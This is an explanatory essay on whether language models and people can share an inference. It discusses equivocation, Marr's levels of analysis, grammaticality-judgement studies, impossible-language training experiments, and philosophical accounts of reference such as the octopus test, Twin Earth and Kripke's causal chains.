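# Whether an AI and a Person Can Reason by the Same Method

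## What it means to reason by the same method

Whether an artificial intelligence and a person can reason by the same method is a question in the philosophy of mind and language, and cognitive scientists now put it to experiment as well. The machines at issue are mostly language models: neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text, then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model writes its arguments in ordinary sentences, so a reader can go through one line by line and accept or reject it as if a colleague had written it. How much the two then have in common depends on what a shared inference requires, and a bad argument shows this more easily than a good one:

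> Every bank is a financial institution.
> The heron stood on the bank.
> So the heron stood on a financial institution.

Both premises can be true, and the argument's pattern is valid. The same pattern would work with "pier" in place of "bank" and "wooden structure" in place of "financial institution". The fault lies in the word "bank", which means a business in the first line and the side of a river in the next. Logicians call this equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines it as exploiting the ambiguity of a term that occurs at least twice in an argument, with different meanings on different occurrences. The heron argument seems to link three terms but contains four, so no shared term connects its premises.

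Two parties therefore share an inference only if they have a grammar that fixes the form of each premise, words that mean the same to both, meanings that stay the same from one premise to the next, and a common rule for drawing the conclusion. The heron argument fails only because a meaning changes between premises, but any of the other three conditions can also fail on its own.

The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example "The police were told to stop drinking on campus after midnight." Even when every word keeps the same meaning, the sentence's grammar leaves open whether the police were the drinkers, and what follows from the sentence depends on the answer. A sentence's logical form is the structure that settles what follows from it.

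Sameness of meaning between the parties is a separate matter from constancy within the argument. Suppose Ann takes "bank" as the business in both premises and Ben takes it as the riverside in both. Each now has a valid argument. Ann doubts that the heron was ever on the building, Ben thinks it absurd to call a riverside a financial institution, and both reject the conclusion without having discussed the same argument. (One ambiguous word is easy to repair. It is harder when two reasoners differ in their whole conceptual framework, the set of categories by which each divides up and describes the world.)

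Someone might reason that every bank is a financial institution, that this insurer is a financial institution, and that this insurer is therefore a bank. The grammar is clear, and each word keeps the same meaning throughout. Anyone who accepts the step as valid is using a different rule of inference from someone who rejects it.

### Verdict, rule and procedure

"The same method" can still mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about machines comes from sliding between them.

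- Agreement in verdict: two reasoners accept the same conclusions from the same premises.
- Agreement in rule: two reasoners are answerable to the same standard of what follows from what, even if each sometimes breaks it.
- Agreement in procedure: two reasoners reach the conclusion by the same sequence of steps.

Someone who accepts any argument whose conclusion is true will agree with a logician on many textbook examples, because textbook writers tend to choose valid arguments with true conclusions. But the two share no rule, and they will disagree when they encounter an invalid argument with a true conclusion. Conversely, two bookkeepers who reach different totals are both bound by the rules of arithmetic, so at least one of them must be wrong.

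These standards fairly closely match a scheme that cognitive scientists have used for decades. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr explained a supermarket cash register at three levels. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect a bill to follow the rules that define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same whether paid for separately or together, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers how the numbers are represented (Arabic, binary, Roman) and the algorithm that works on them, such as adding the rightmost digits and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware.

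Agreement in procedure belongs to Marr's middle level. Agreement in verdict and agreement in rule both belong to the top level, though some later accounts keep only the verdict there. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, and *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, both equate the top, computational level with the input-output mapping. But Marr also included the "why" at that level. The shoppers' conditions determine what the register should print, even when it jams and prints something else, and that is close to what agreement in rule requires. Marr compared his top level to Noam Chomsky's notion of competence, which is roughly what a speaker knows of a language, as opposed to what they say on a given occasion.

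None of the three standards includes a hardware requirement. On Marr's account, a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register, so the difference between neurons and silicon does not by itself rule out even a shared procedure.

Addition also shows how much people's methods can differ. To add 27 and 45 on paper, most people start at the right. They add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, then add 1, 2 and 4 to get 7. A user of a Japanese abacus usually starts at the left, adding four tens to the two tens to make six. The units column shows seven and has no room for five more, so the user takes five away from it and adds another ten. Both methods must follow the rules of arithmetic, and both give 72, but the number 12 never appears on the abacus.

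Practised abacus users can calculate without a physical abacus. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2016) reviewed experiments suggesting that experts calculate on an imagined abacus, while other people rely mainly on language. In one experiment with three national champions in mental calculation, visual-spatial tasks disrupted memory for digits more than listening and speaking tasks did, and the pattern reversed for letters. In another case, a trained abacus user found, two months after a right-hemisphere stroke, that she could no longer use her mental abacus in a digit-memory test. Li and colleagues warn that most of the evidence compares experts with non-experts at a single time, so the differences may arise because people with strong spatial ability were more likely to take up the abacus. Experts' own reports are also consistent with the use of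 an imagined abacus. In *Neural Processing Mechanism of Mental Calculation Based on Cerebral Oscillatory Changes*, experts reported watching beads move, while non-experts reported using memorised tables.

Arithmetic might be a special case, since schools teach different techniques for it. Deduction is a better test, because few people learn any technique for it. Bacon, Handley and Newstead (2003), in *Individual differences in strategies for syllogistic reasoning*, had people solve syllogisms (arguments with two premises about classes of things) while writing down or speaking their thoughts. Some worked verbally and some spatially. Bacon's thesis (2003), *Individual differences and strategies for human reasoning*, describes the two approaches. Given that every heron is a wader and every wader is a bird, a verbal reasoner replaces "wader" in the first premise with "bird" from the second. A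 spatial reasoner pictures a circle of herons inside a circle of waders inside a circle of birds, and reads off the result. The strategies draw differently on verbal and spatial memory, which suggests that the reasoners differ in more than how they describe their thinking. Yet Bacon and colleagues found few differences between the groups in accuracy or in the type of conclusion. Ford (1995) had earlier found that the groups did perform differently, so whether they reach similar results may depend on the problems.

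A larger study suggests that people solving the same kind of problem use many of the same moves but don't all follow the same procedure. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to voice their thoughts while playing the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four given numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. A language model converted the 4,947 attempts left after exclusions into maps of the steps that each player tried. The players' sequences of two or three operations clustered far more than those of a simulated player choosing legal moves at random. But 58% of the players never set a subgoal, such as looking for a 4 and a 6 to multiply. Some may have set subgoals without mentioning them, and the model's coding agreed with human coders less well than the humans agreed with each other.

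We accept that abacus users really add and that people who picture circles really deduce, even though others use different procedures. We treat people as reasoning by the same method if they follow the same rule, and if their conclusions agree often enough to make it believable that they do. Requiring a machine to use the same procedure as well would be a stricter standard, and would need a reason.

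Psychologists who offer a program as a theory of human thought need it to work the way human thought works. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a posting in a University of Southampton discussion archive, calls a match at the level of the program "strong equivalence" and a match in input and output only "weak equivalence". Whether to accept a machine's argument is a different question, and answering it requires less than strong equivalence.

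Matching a person's verdicts is not enough to show that a machine reasons by the same method, as a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block illustrates. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) retells it. A team with unlimited time writes out in advance a good answer to anything an examiner could ask, and the machine, now usually called Blockhead, only looks the answers up. It could match a person's verdicts throughout, but most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. The case excludes only one procedure, retrieval, and leaves every other open. It applies to people too, since a student who has found the answer key online doesn't show understanding by getting full marks. Machines require more checking, though, because their training text may contain the test questions. It seems right to ask of machines what people ask of each other, that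 they follow the same rule, and to ask for more evidence of it.

### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. In an example from Millière and Buckner, GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Token boundaries need not match units of meaning. GPT-3, an earlier model, received the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". This inconsistency helps explain why such models had trouble with long sums.

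The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. In training, it receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The cat is on the", it might give "mat" a high probability. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over billions of such steps, the predictions become very good without anyone writing in rules of grammar or logic.

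A trained model computes a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. The program could pick the most probable token every time, but it usually samples, meaning that it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

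Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. An older kind of language software, the word-embedding model, gave each word a single fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant a riverside or a business. Current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the other tokens in the text affect how the network processes each one. The activations for "bank" can then differ depending on whether a heron or a mortgage came before it. Researchers have to test by experiment whether the activations differ in the right way and stay the same when they should.

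Prediction alone does not make a model truthful or helpful, so developers train it further. In one common technique, which Millière and Buckner describe, people rank alternative answers, a separate model learns to score answers as those people would, and developers use the scores to adjust the original model's parameters. Developers of recent models also reward solutions that a program can check, such as computer code. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that writing these steps improves accuracy on problems with several stages.

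### Why the question is open

A language model learns from human text in a way that no human does. Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, was trained on two trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than ten thousand years to read that much. A child hears far fewer words, but from people who point at what they are naming and notice when the child misunderstands a word.

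Floridi and colleagues think a model appears to reason because of the text it was trained on. That text contains many explanations and proofs written by people, and the model learns their typical form. Asking it to think step by step leads it to write in a style that is associated with correct answers in the training data. They think the model makes no inferences, however good the result looks.

Describing a mechanism in low-level terms does not settle what it can do. Millière and Buckner call assuming otherwise the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. To show that a next-token predictor cannot carry out deductions, a critic would need evidence that no such system could implement them. A system that learns the typical shape of valid arguments well enough, over enough cases, might learn the rule they follow, or it might learn something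 that resembles the rule only where the training text was plentiful.

A more careful version of the sceptical argument starts from the model's purpose. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to these systems and begins its top-level analysis with the training objective, next-token prediction, because people understand that part best. If that objective were also the standard for judging a model's arguments, models and people could never agree in rule, since nobody judges a proof by how probable its wording is. But the standard for a reasoner's arguments can differ from the pressure that shaped the reasoner. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet mathematicians judge proofs by whether they are valid.

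A model's training does show in its errors, though. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, when asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in writing. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but its errors still help show how it counted. A person who counts one letter at a time has no such preference for 30. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and by that test GPT-4 was not counting as people do. It is less clear whether GPT-4 was answerable to the same rule. People also break rules they accept, for instance by judging an argument valid because they like its conclusion, and Ku and colleagues caution that poor performance may come from the phrasing of the question rather than a lack of ability. The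 counting result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 used a different procedure, but much weaker evidence that it was answerable to a different rule.

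## Grammar and what it contributes to an inference

The sentence "Every editor rejected a paper" has two readings. It can mean that there is one paper every editor rejected, or that each editor rejected some paper, not necessarily the same one. If Ann and Ben are both editors, only the first reading implies that there is a paper they both rejected.

That depends on which of two logical forms the sentence has. Logicians write them with the symbols ∀ ("for every"), ∃ ("there is at least one"), → ("if ... then") and ∧ ("and").

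- The loose reading: ∀x (Editor(x) → ∃y (Paper(y) ∧ Rejected(x, y))). For every x, if x is an editor, then there is at least one paper that x rejected.
- The strict reading: ∃y (Paper(y) ∧ ∀x (Editor(x) → Rejected(x, y))). There is at least one paper that every editor rejected.

On the loose reading, Ann may have rejected only a paper about herons and Ben only one about mortgages. If every other editor also rejected something, the premise is true but the conclusion is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow. On the strict reading it does follow, because all the editors, including Ann and Ben, rejected the same paper. The strict reading also entails the loose one, since editors who all rejected the same paper each rejected at least one. So someone who hears the strict reading when the speaker meant the loose one will draw every conclusion that follows from what the speaker meant, plus some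 that don't.

"Every editor rejected a paper" has the same words in the same order on both readings, but the words combine differently. Compositionality is the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how those parts combine. On the loose reading, "rejected" combines with "a paper" first, which gives the property of having rejected at least one paper. "Every editor" then adds that each editor has this property. On the strict reading, "every editor" combines with "rejected" first, which gives the property of having been rejected by every editor. "A paper" then adds that at least one paper has this property.

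Compositionality would explain how people understand sentences they have never seen before. It also explains why an inference still holds when the subject changes. "Every heron ate a fish", for example, has the same two forms and permits the same conclusions. Formal semantics, the mathematical study of how meanings combine, relies on this. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer 25 commentaries on their work on language models and linguistics. In one commentary, Goodale and Mascarenhas defend treating words such as "editor" as placeholders in order to study how meanings combine. Futrell and Mahowald accept that this has worked well for "every", "some" and "if", but they want a theory that also covers content words and context. They think language models may have learned to carry out something like formal semantics in their activations. Researchers in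 the early 2010s tried to build such a system by hand and could not make it work at scale. It is still an open question whether training has produced one.

### Judging sentences

The best-known dispute over whether models have human grammar is about whether a model can tell a well-formed sentence from an ill-formed one, which is more basic than telling the loose reading from the strict one. A model that can't recognize ill-formed sentences is unlikely to assign the right logical forms, and even one that can might miss the difference between the two readings.

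Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT on 80 English sentences. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. One phenomenon was centre embedding, where clauses sit inside other clauses. An ungrammatical example is "The paper that the editor who the journal hired was lost", in which "the editor" has no verb. The researchers asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct, for a total of 2,400 answers. The models were right 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and none of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Roughly one answer in five differed from the model's previous answer to the same sentence. Dentella and colleagues also tested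 80 people on the sentences, and concluded that the models' judgements had flaws that human judgements lack.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. Many fluent speakers can't state the rules they follow. So Hu and colleagues paired each sentence with a near-copy that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, where people were also below chance, at 47.1%. The size of a model's preference also predicted how many people would accept a sentence (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67, negative because people accepted less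 surprising sentences more often).

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. The response format also differed, since people had pressed one of two keys while the models answered freely. When they gave models the exact prompt people had seen, the two GPT-3 versions stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the people.

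Leivada and colleagues (2024) replied that applying different evaluation standards to humans and models overestimates the models' performance. This seems right about the paired sentences, because people had to accept or reject one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to favour the better of two, which can't reveal a bias towards "yes". But the objection applies much less to the retest, which gave the models the same prompt as the people. The original finding probably holds for GPT-3 models asked directly for a judgement, but it is weak evidence about later models.

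People and models agree more closely in more recent tests. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate sentences, some of them damaged by machine translation. The sentences came from material published after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them. The ratings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 means perfect agreement in order. Two smaller open models scored 0.88 and 0.84. A fourth model scored only 0.39, apparently because its developers hadn't trained it to follow prompts.

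Murphy and colleagues (2025) posed a puzzle about an invented word, "glart", which can mean either a group of aliens or the act of pleasing. The puzzle asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald put it to Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which gave the intended answer. The model added that the roles in the sentence would change if the verb worked like Spanish "me gusta", where the thing liked is the subject. This is an anecdote, and Futrell and Mahowald don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts. They also suspect many people would fail this one.

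### Impossible languages

A model could make the same judgements as people while using the wrong kind of rule. To turn "The editor who is ill is leaving" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had seen only simple sentences might instead move whichever "is" comes first, and would make mistakes only on sentences like this one. Linguists call the speakers' rule hierarchical because it depends on how phrases nest, and the shortcut linear because it depends only on word order. Futrell and Mahowald report that an older type of network learned a linear shortcut for forming questions. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) got models to learn the hierarchical rule from the same data by changing the training objective.

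Noam Chomsky has long argued that human languages use hierarchical rules because people are born disposed to learn such rules. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that systems like ChatGPT "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a system learns any pattern equally well, its success with English can't explain why human languages have the rules they do.

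Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by making languages that no human community could plausibly speak. They altered an English corpus in three ways:

- Shuffling: they reordered the tokens of each sentence, either at random, by a fixed scheme that depended on sentence length, or within small windows.
- Reversal: they reversed the whole sentence, or everything after a randomly placed marker.
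- Counting: they removed the ending from each present-tense verb and put a marker for singular or plural four words (or four tokens) later. "She rejects the very long paper" becomes "She reject the very long paper S". In the control version, the marker comes straight after the verb.

They then trained copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, from scratch on each language. They mainly measured perplexity on new sentences, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Models trained on unaltered English had lower perplexity throughout training than those trained on any shuffled version, and the random shuffle produced the highest. Models trained on reversed languages came much closer to their control, and those trained on the counting languages were barely distinguishable from theirs.

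A misplaced marker affects only a small part of a sentence, so an average over all tokens could hide a difference. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured surprisal at the marker itself. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. This value was lowest when the marker came straight after the verb. The models also learned the rules that place the marker by counting, but less well.

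It isn't clear that this last result concerns hierarchy. Hunter (2025) objects that the study doesn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. The control rule, "put the marker right after the verb", is itself a rule about linear position, with a count of zero. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased toward locality, where words that help predict each other are close together. That bias would explain why shuffling hurts learning so much, and it needn't involve nested phrases.

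Two follow-ups in other languages had conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. Each language was easier to learn than all its shuffled and reversed versions, except that Italian with each pair of tokens swapped was about as easy as Italian. But the possible languages as a group did not separate cleanly from the impossible ones, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English with its tokens shuffled in windows of three.

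*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared Wikipedia text in nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for the models to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder, while full reversal made only two harder. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and used other training settings, and they acknowledge that these choices could have affected the results. They add that a good measure of how natural a language is for a model shouldn't depend on such details, so this sensitivity is a reason to distrust the method, and it counts against the favourable results too.

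*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again used GPT-2 small. On a corpus the size of Kallini and colleagues', reversed English had 1.26 times the prediction error of normal English. A version with an artificial negation rule, which left most of the word order intact, was no harder to predict than normal English, with 0.97 times the error.

Critics and defenders also disagree about what would count as success. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models that easily learn even some impossible languages are not adequate models of human learning. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the Kallini study, reply that people may fail the same test. Adults in an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003) learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language.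 Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, see a more basic problem, which is that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar.

Chomsky's claim looks too strong as stated, since heavily shuffled languages are harder for GPT-2 to learn. The evidence is limited and mixed for counting rules, which are closer to what he had in mind. All of these training experiments used models much smaller than current ones.

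The dispute matters a good deal for theories of how children learn language, but less for whether a person and a model can share an inference. An adult who learns English from textbooks learns it differently from a child, and perhaps with different biases, but both can find the same two readings in "Every editor rejected a paper."

### Different machinery for the same grammar

Lappin argues that people and models process and represent grammar very differently, even when they make the same judgements. One of his examples is subject-verb agreement. In "The papers that the editor near the window holds are long", "holds" must agree with "editor", although three words separate them. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 and a similar model were nearly perfect when the subject and verb were adjacent but fell below chance when a short phrase came between them. People did better than the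 models on the longer sentences.

Lampinen (2024) pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had not. When he gave two examples to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, its small version did at least as well as people, and its large version did better than them on almost every structure. Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute such results to memory, because a model has perfect access to all the text in front of it, while people lose track of a subject as more words follow.

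Lappin's other case comes from Jang and colleagues' rating experiment, which sometimes showed an image before the sentence. Earlier work had found that reading some text first moves people's ratings towards the middle of the scale, so bad sentences score higher and good ones lower. Seeing an image first had almost no such effect on people's ratings, but it did affect the models' ratings this way. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can ignore an image when they judge a sentence, while models include it in their processing of whatever comes next.

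As with GPT-4's letter counting, this is better evidence of a different procedure than of a different rule. Someone who loses track of the subject in a long sentence still accepts that the verb should agree with it, and will correct the mistake when they see the sentence written out. Kallini and colleagues also found something inside GPT-2 that resembles the grammarian's description. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its activations with those from the plural version, and found that the model now predicted the plural marker. In the early layers, the activations that mattered were at the subject, and in the later layers they were at the end of the text so far. Futrell and Mahowald take such findings to show that models represent the kinds of structure linguists describe, though in an unexpected format. They concede that models sometimes parse sentences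 wrongly and don't always generalise as people do.

### Grammar, thought and general inference

Knowing a language's grammar and reasoning well in that language may be separate abilities. As Lappin reports, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) call the first formal linguistic competence, which covers purely linguistic tasks, and the second functional linguistic competence, the ability to reason about the real world in language. They argue that the human brain handles the two with distinct mechanisms, and that models are much better at the first. (The reasoning tests that Lappin himself cites mostly used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o, so they don't tell us much about the systems of late 2026.)

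In *Language and Thought* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild imagines a system with formal competence and almost nothing else. When asked why different US states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and on topic, but it doesn't answer the question.

The editors' sentence requires both formal and functional competence. Recognizing that it has two readings takes formal competence. Working out which one the speaker meant usually takes knowledge of journals and editors, which is functional. Deducing something from the chosen reading is harder to classify, because it uses only the sentence's logical form but is already reasoning.

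Rothschild thinks the two abilities are closely connected in machines. He starts from the observation that, as of mid-2025, only AI systems trained extensively on language could draw reasonable inferences across many subjects, such as physics, other people's motives and numbers. Systems for playing games or recognising faces did superbly at one kind of task but couldn't transfer what they had learned.

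Rothschild's explanation is that language compresses information. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of it detail that doesn't matter. Predicting what comes next is far easier when there are fewer possibilities and the relevant facts are already picked out. Chess notation is also compact, but it can only describe chess. Because language is both compact and general, Rothschild concludes that it makes general inference computationally tractable. He says some findings would prove him wrong, such as a system with no language training that could continue videos in ways that showed a strong grasp of causes, agents and numbers.

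Rothschild's argument supports a role for language more than a role for grammar. He notes that a model learns a language and a vast amount of information about the world at the same time, so its success can't show what language alone contributes. Compositional grammar presumably helps, since it lets a limited vocabulary describe an unlimited range of situations, but his evidence doesn't isolate its effect.

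It is also unclear how far the argument extends to people. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), whom Rothschild quotes, hold that language is mainly a tool for communication and isn't necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested. Infants and animals reason about objects, agents and causes without words. Rothschild accepts this and claims only that language may make some inferences much easier for us. His best example in humans is arithmetic, where people seem to need number words or other symbols to grasp exact quantities above three.

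If people do much of their general reasoning in sentences, a grammar they share with a model would be part of a shared procedure. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, people mostly reach their conclusions in some other form and then put them into words. In that case, a person and a model could agree on the logical form of every line of an argument, and on what follows from it, even though the person did most of their thinking outside language.

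## Whether a model's words refer to what ours refer to

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, or kind of thing, it is about. Two reasoners can agree on the logical form of "Every heron is a wader" and still mean different things by "heron". If a model outputs that sentence and a person accepts it, they agree only if the model's word also refers to herons.

A model trained only on text has never encountered a heron, so many people doubt that its words refer to anything. Similar doubts predate language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers look fluent from outside, but he doesn't understand any of them. In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of what connects a system's symbols to the world if its rules connect them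 only to other symbols. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Searle was asking whether a computer could understand, while Harnad was asking what it takes for a system's states to mean anything.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

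As a forecast, this was wrong, since current models readily give advice about bears. But Bender and Koller mainly claimed that a system can't learn what marks are about from form alone (the marks and how they are arranged), and good advice doesn't refute that. Whether they are right depends on what gives a word its meaning, which philosophers disagree about. Four accounts matter most here.

### What the speaker intends

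Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If the most natural interpretation in the circumstances settled the meaning, her statement would be true. So her intention must settle the meaning, at least in part.

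The same goes for words whose meaning shifts with context. If Malik is five and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true when the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false when she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words by arguing that marks and sounds have meaning only through conventions, which vary. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions. Her intention isn't always enough, though. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to think that her listeners will understand.

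None of this has to be conscious. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. She means the animal if a thought containing the animal concept explains why she spoke.

They give several reasons for the second premise. Tokens often don't match units of meaning. Developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and there is nothing in the network's numbers to show that they stand for words. Training rewards prediction, so if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about.

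That last claim is true only at the first step. As Grindrod explains, attention then adjusts the vector to the surrounding words, and the later vectors for "bat" can differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. So a model might have something like what Sita has, namely two internal states that correspond to the two meanings, one of which leads to the output. (Whether models hold such states steadily enough for them to count as intentions is a further question, and an experimental one.)

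Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, so a difference between two vectors doesn't make one of them about mammals. This is fair, but it replaces the objection that models can't tell the two senses of "bat" apart with the objection that nothing connects a model's internal states with the world. Patterns of firing neurons don't carry their own interpretation either, so some further fact has to connect them with bats, and that fact might also hold for models.

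Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why outputs they consider meaningless are so useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They think there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But readers learn something true if they take it to mean the animal, whereas the sentence is obviously false if they take it to mean the sports equipment. Readers sensibly choose the first interpretation, in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and compare it with the meaning we might read into an ant's trail that happened to look like an English sentence.

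If they are right, a person checking a model's proof is reading the argument into the text. The argument may still be valid, but the model contributes nothing to its meaning. The ant comparison seems weak, though. If an ant's trail looked like a sentence about bats, the sentence would be true only by luck, whereas models' sentences about bats are true far more often than luck would explain. The obvious reason is that models learned from people who were writing about bats. It remains unclear whether this history gives the words their meaning or only makes it useful to treat them as if they had meaning.

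### Where the words come from

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water" and drew the same inferences about it. Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because the speakers had been talking about different liquids.

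Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, who pass the name on to others. Eventually someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman" in a marketplace can use it to refer to Richard Feynman, even if they know almost nothing about him, because a chain of use connects them to him.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this to models. Its example is Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence falsely claims that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel proved. If Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though Gödel is the person who fits Luke's only substantive belief about Peano. Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell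 him from Gödel, but he can refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it traces back to Peano.

Suppose a model trained on the same text produces the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its lack of contact with Peano doesn't prevent it from referring to him, because Luke has had no contact with him either. This answers the argument from form. The model's training text consists of marks that people have used to refer to things, and that history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model can't detect it. Whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think it plausible that the model belongs, but don't claim to prove it.

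They also ask us to imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a text screen. They expect most people to agree that Izzy's words refer to the outside world. That seems right, but the case is less helpful than it looks because Izzy is human, and we may be assuming that he has the intentions that critics say models lack.

Kripke thought that to borrow a name, a person must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, their use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model with no intentions can't borrow a reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, because children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or speech communities. They think it is at most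 an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that they require only implicit intentions and that models lack even those. They add that a general intention to use words as the community does wouldn't settle whether someone who said "bat" meant the animal or the sports equipment.

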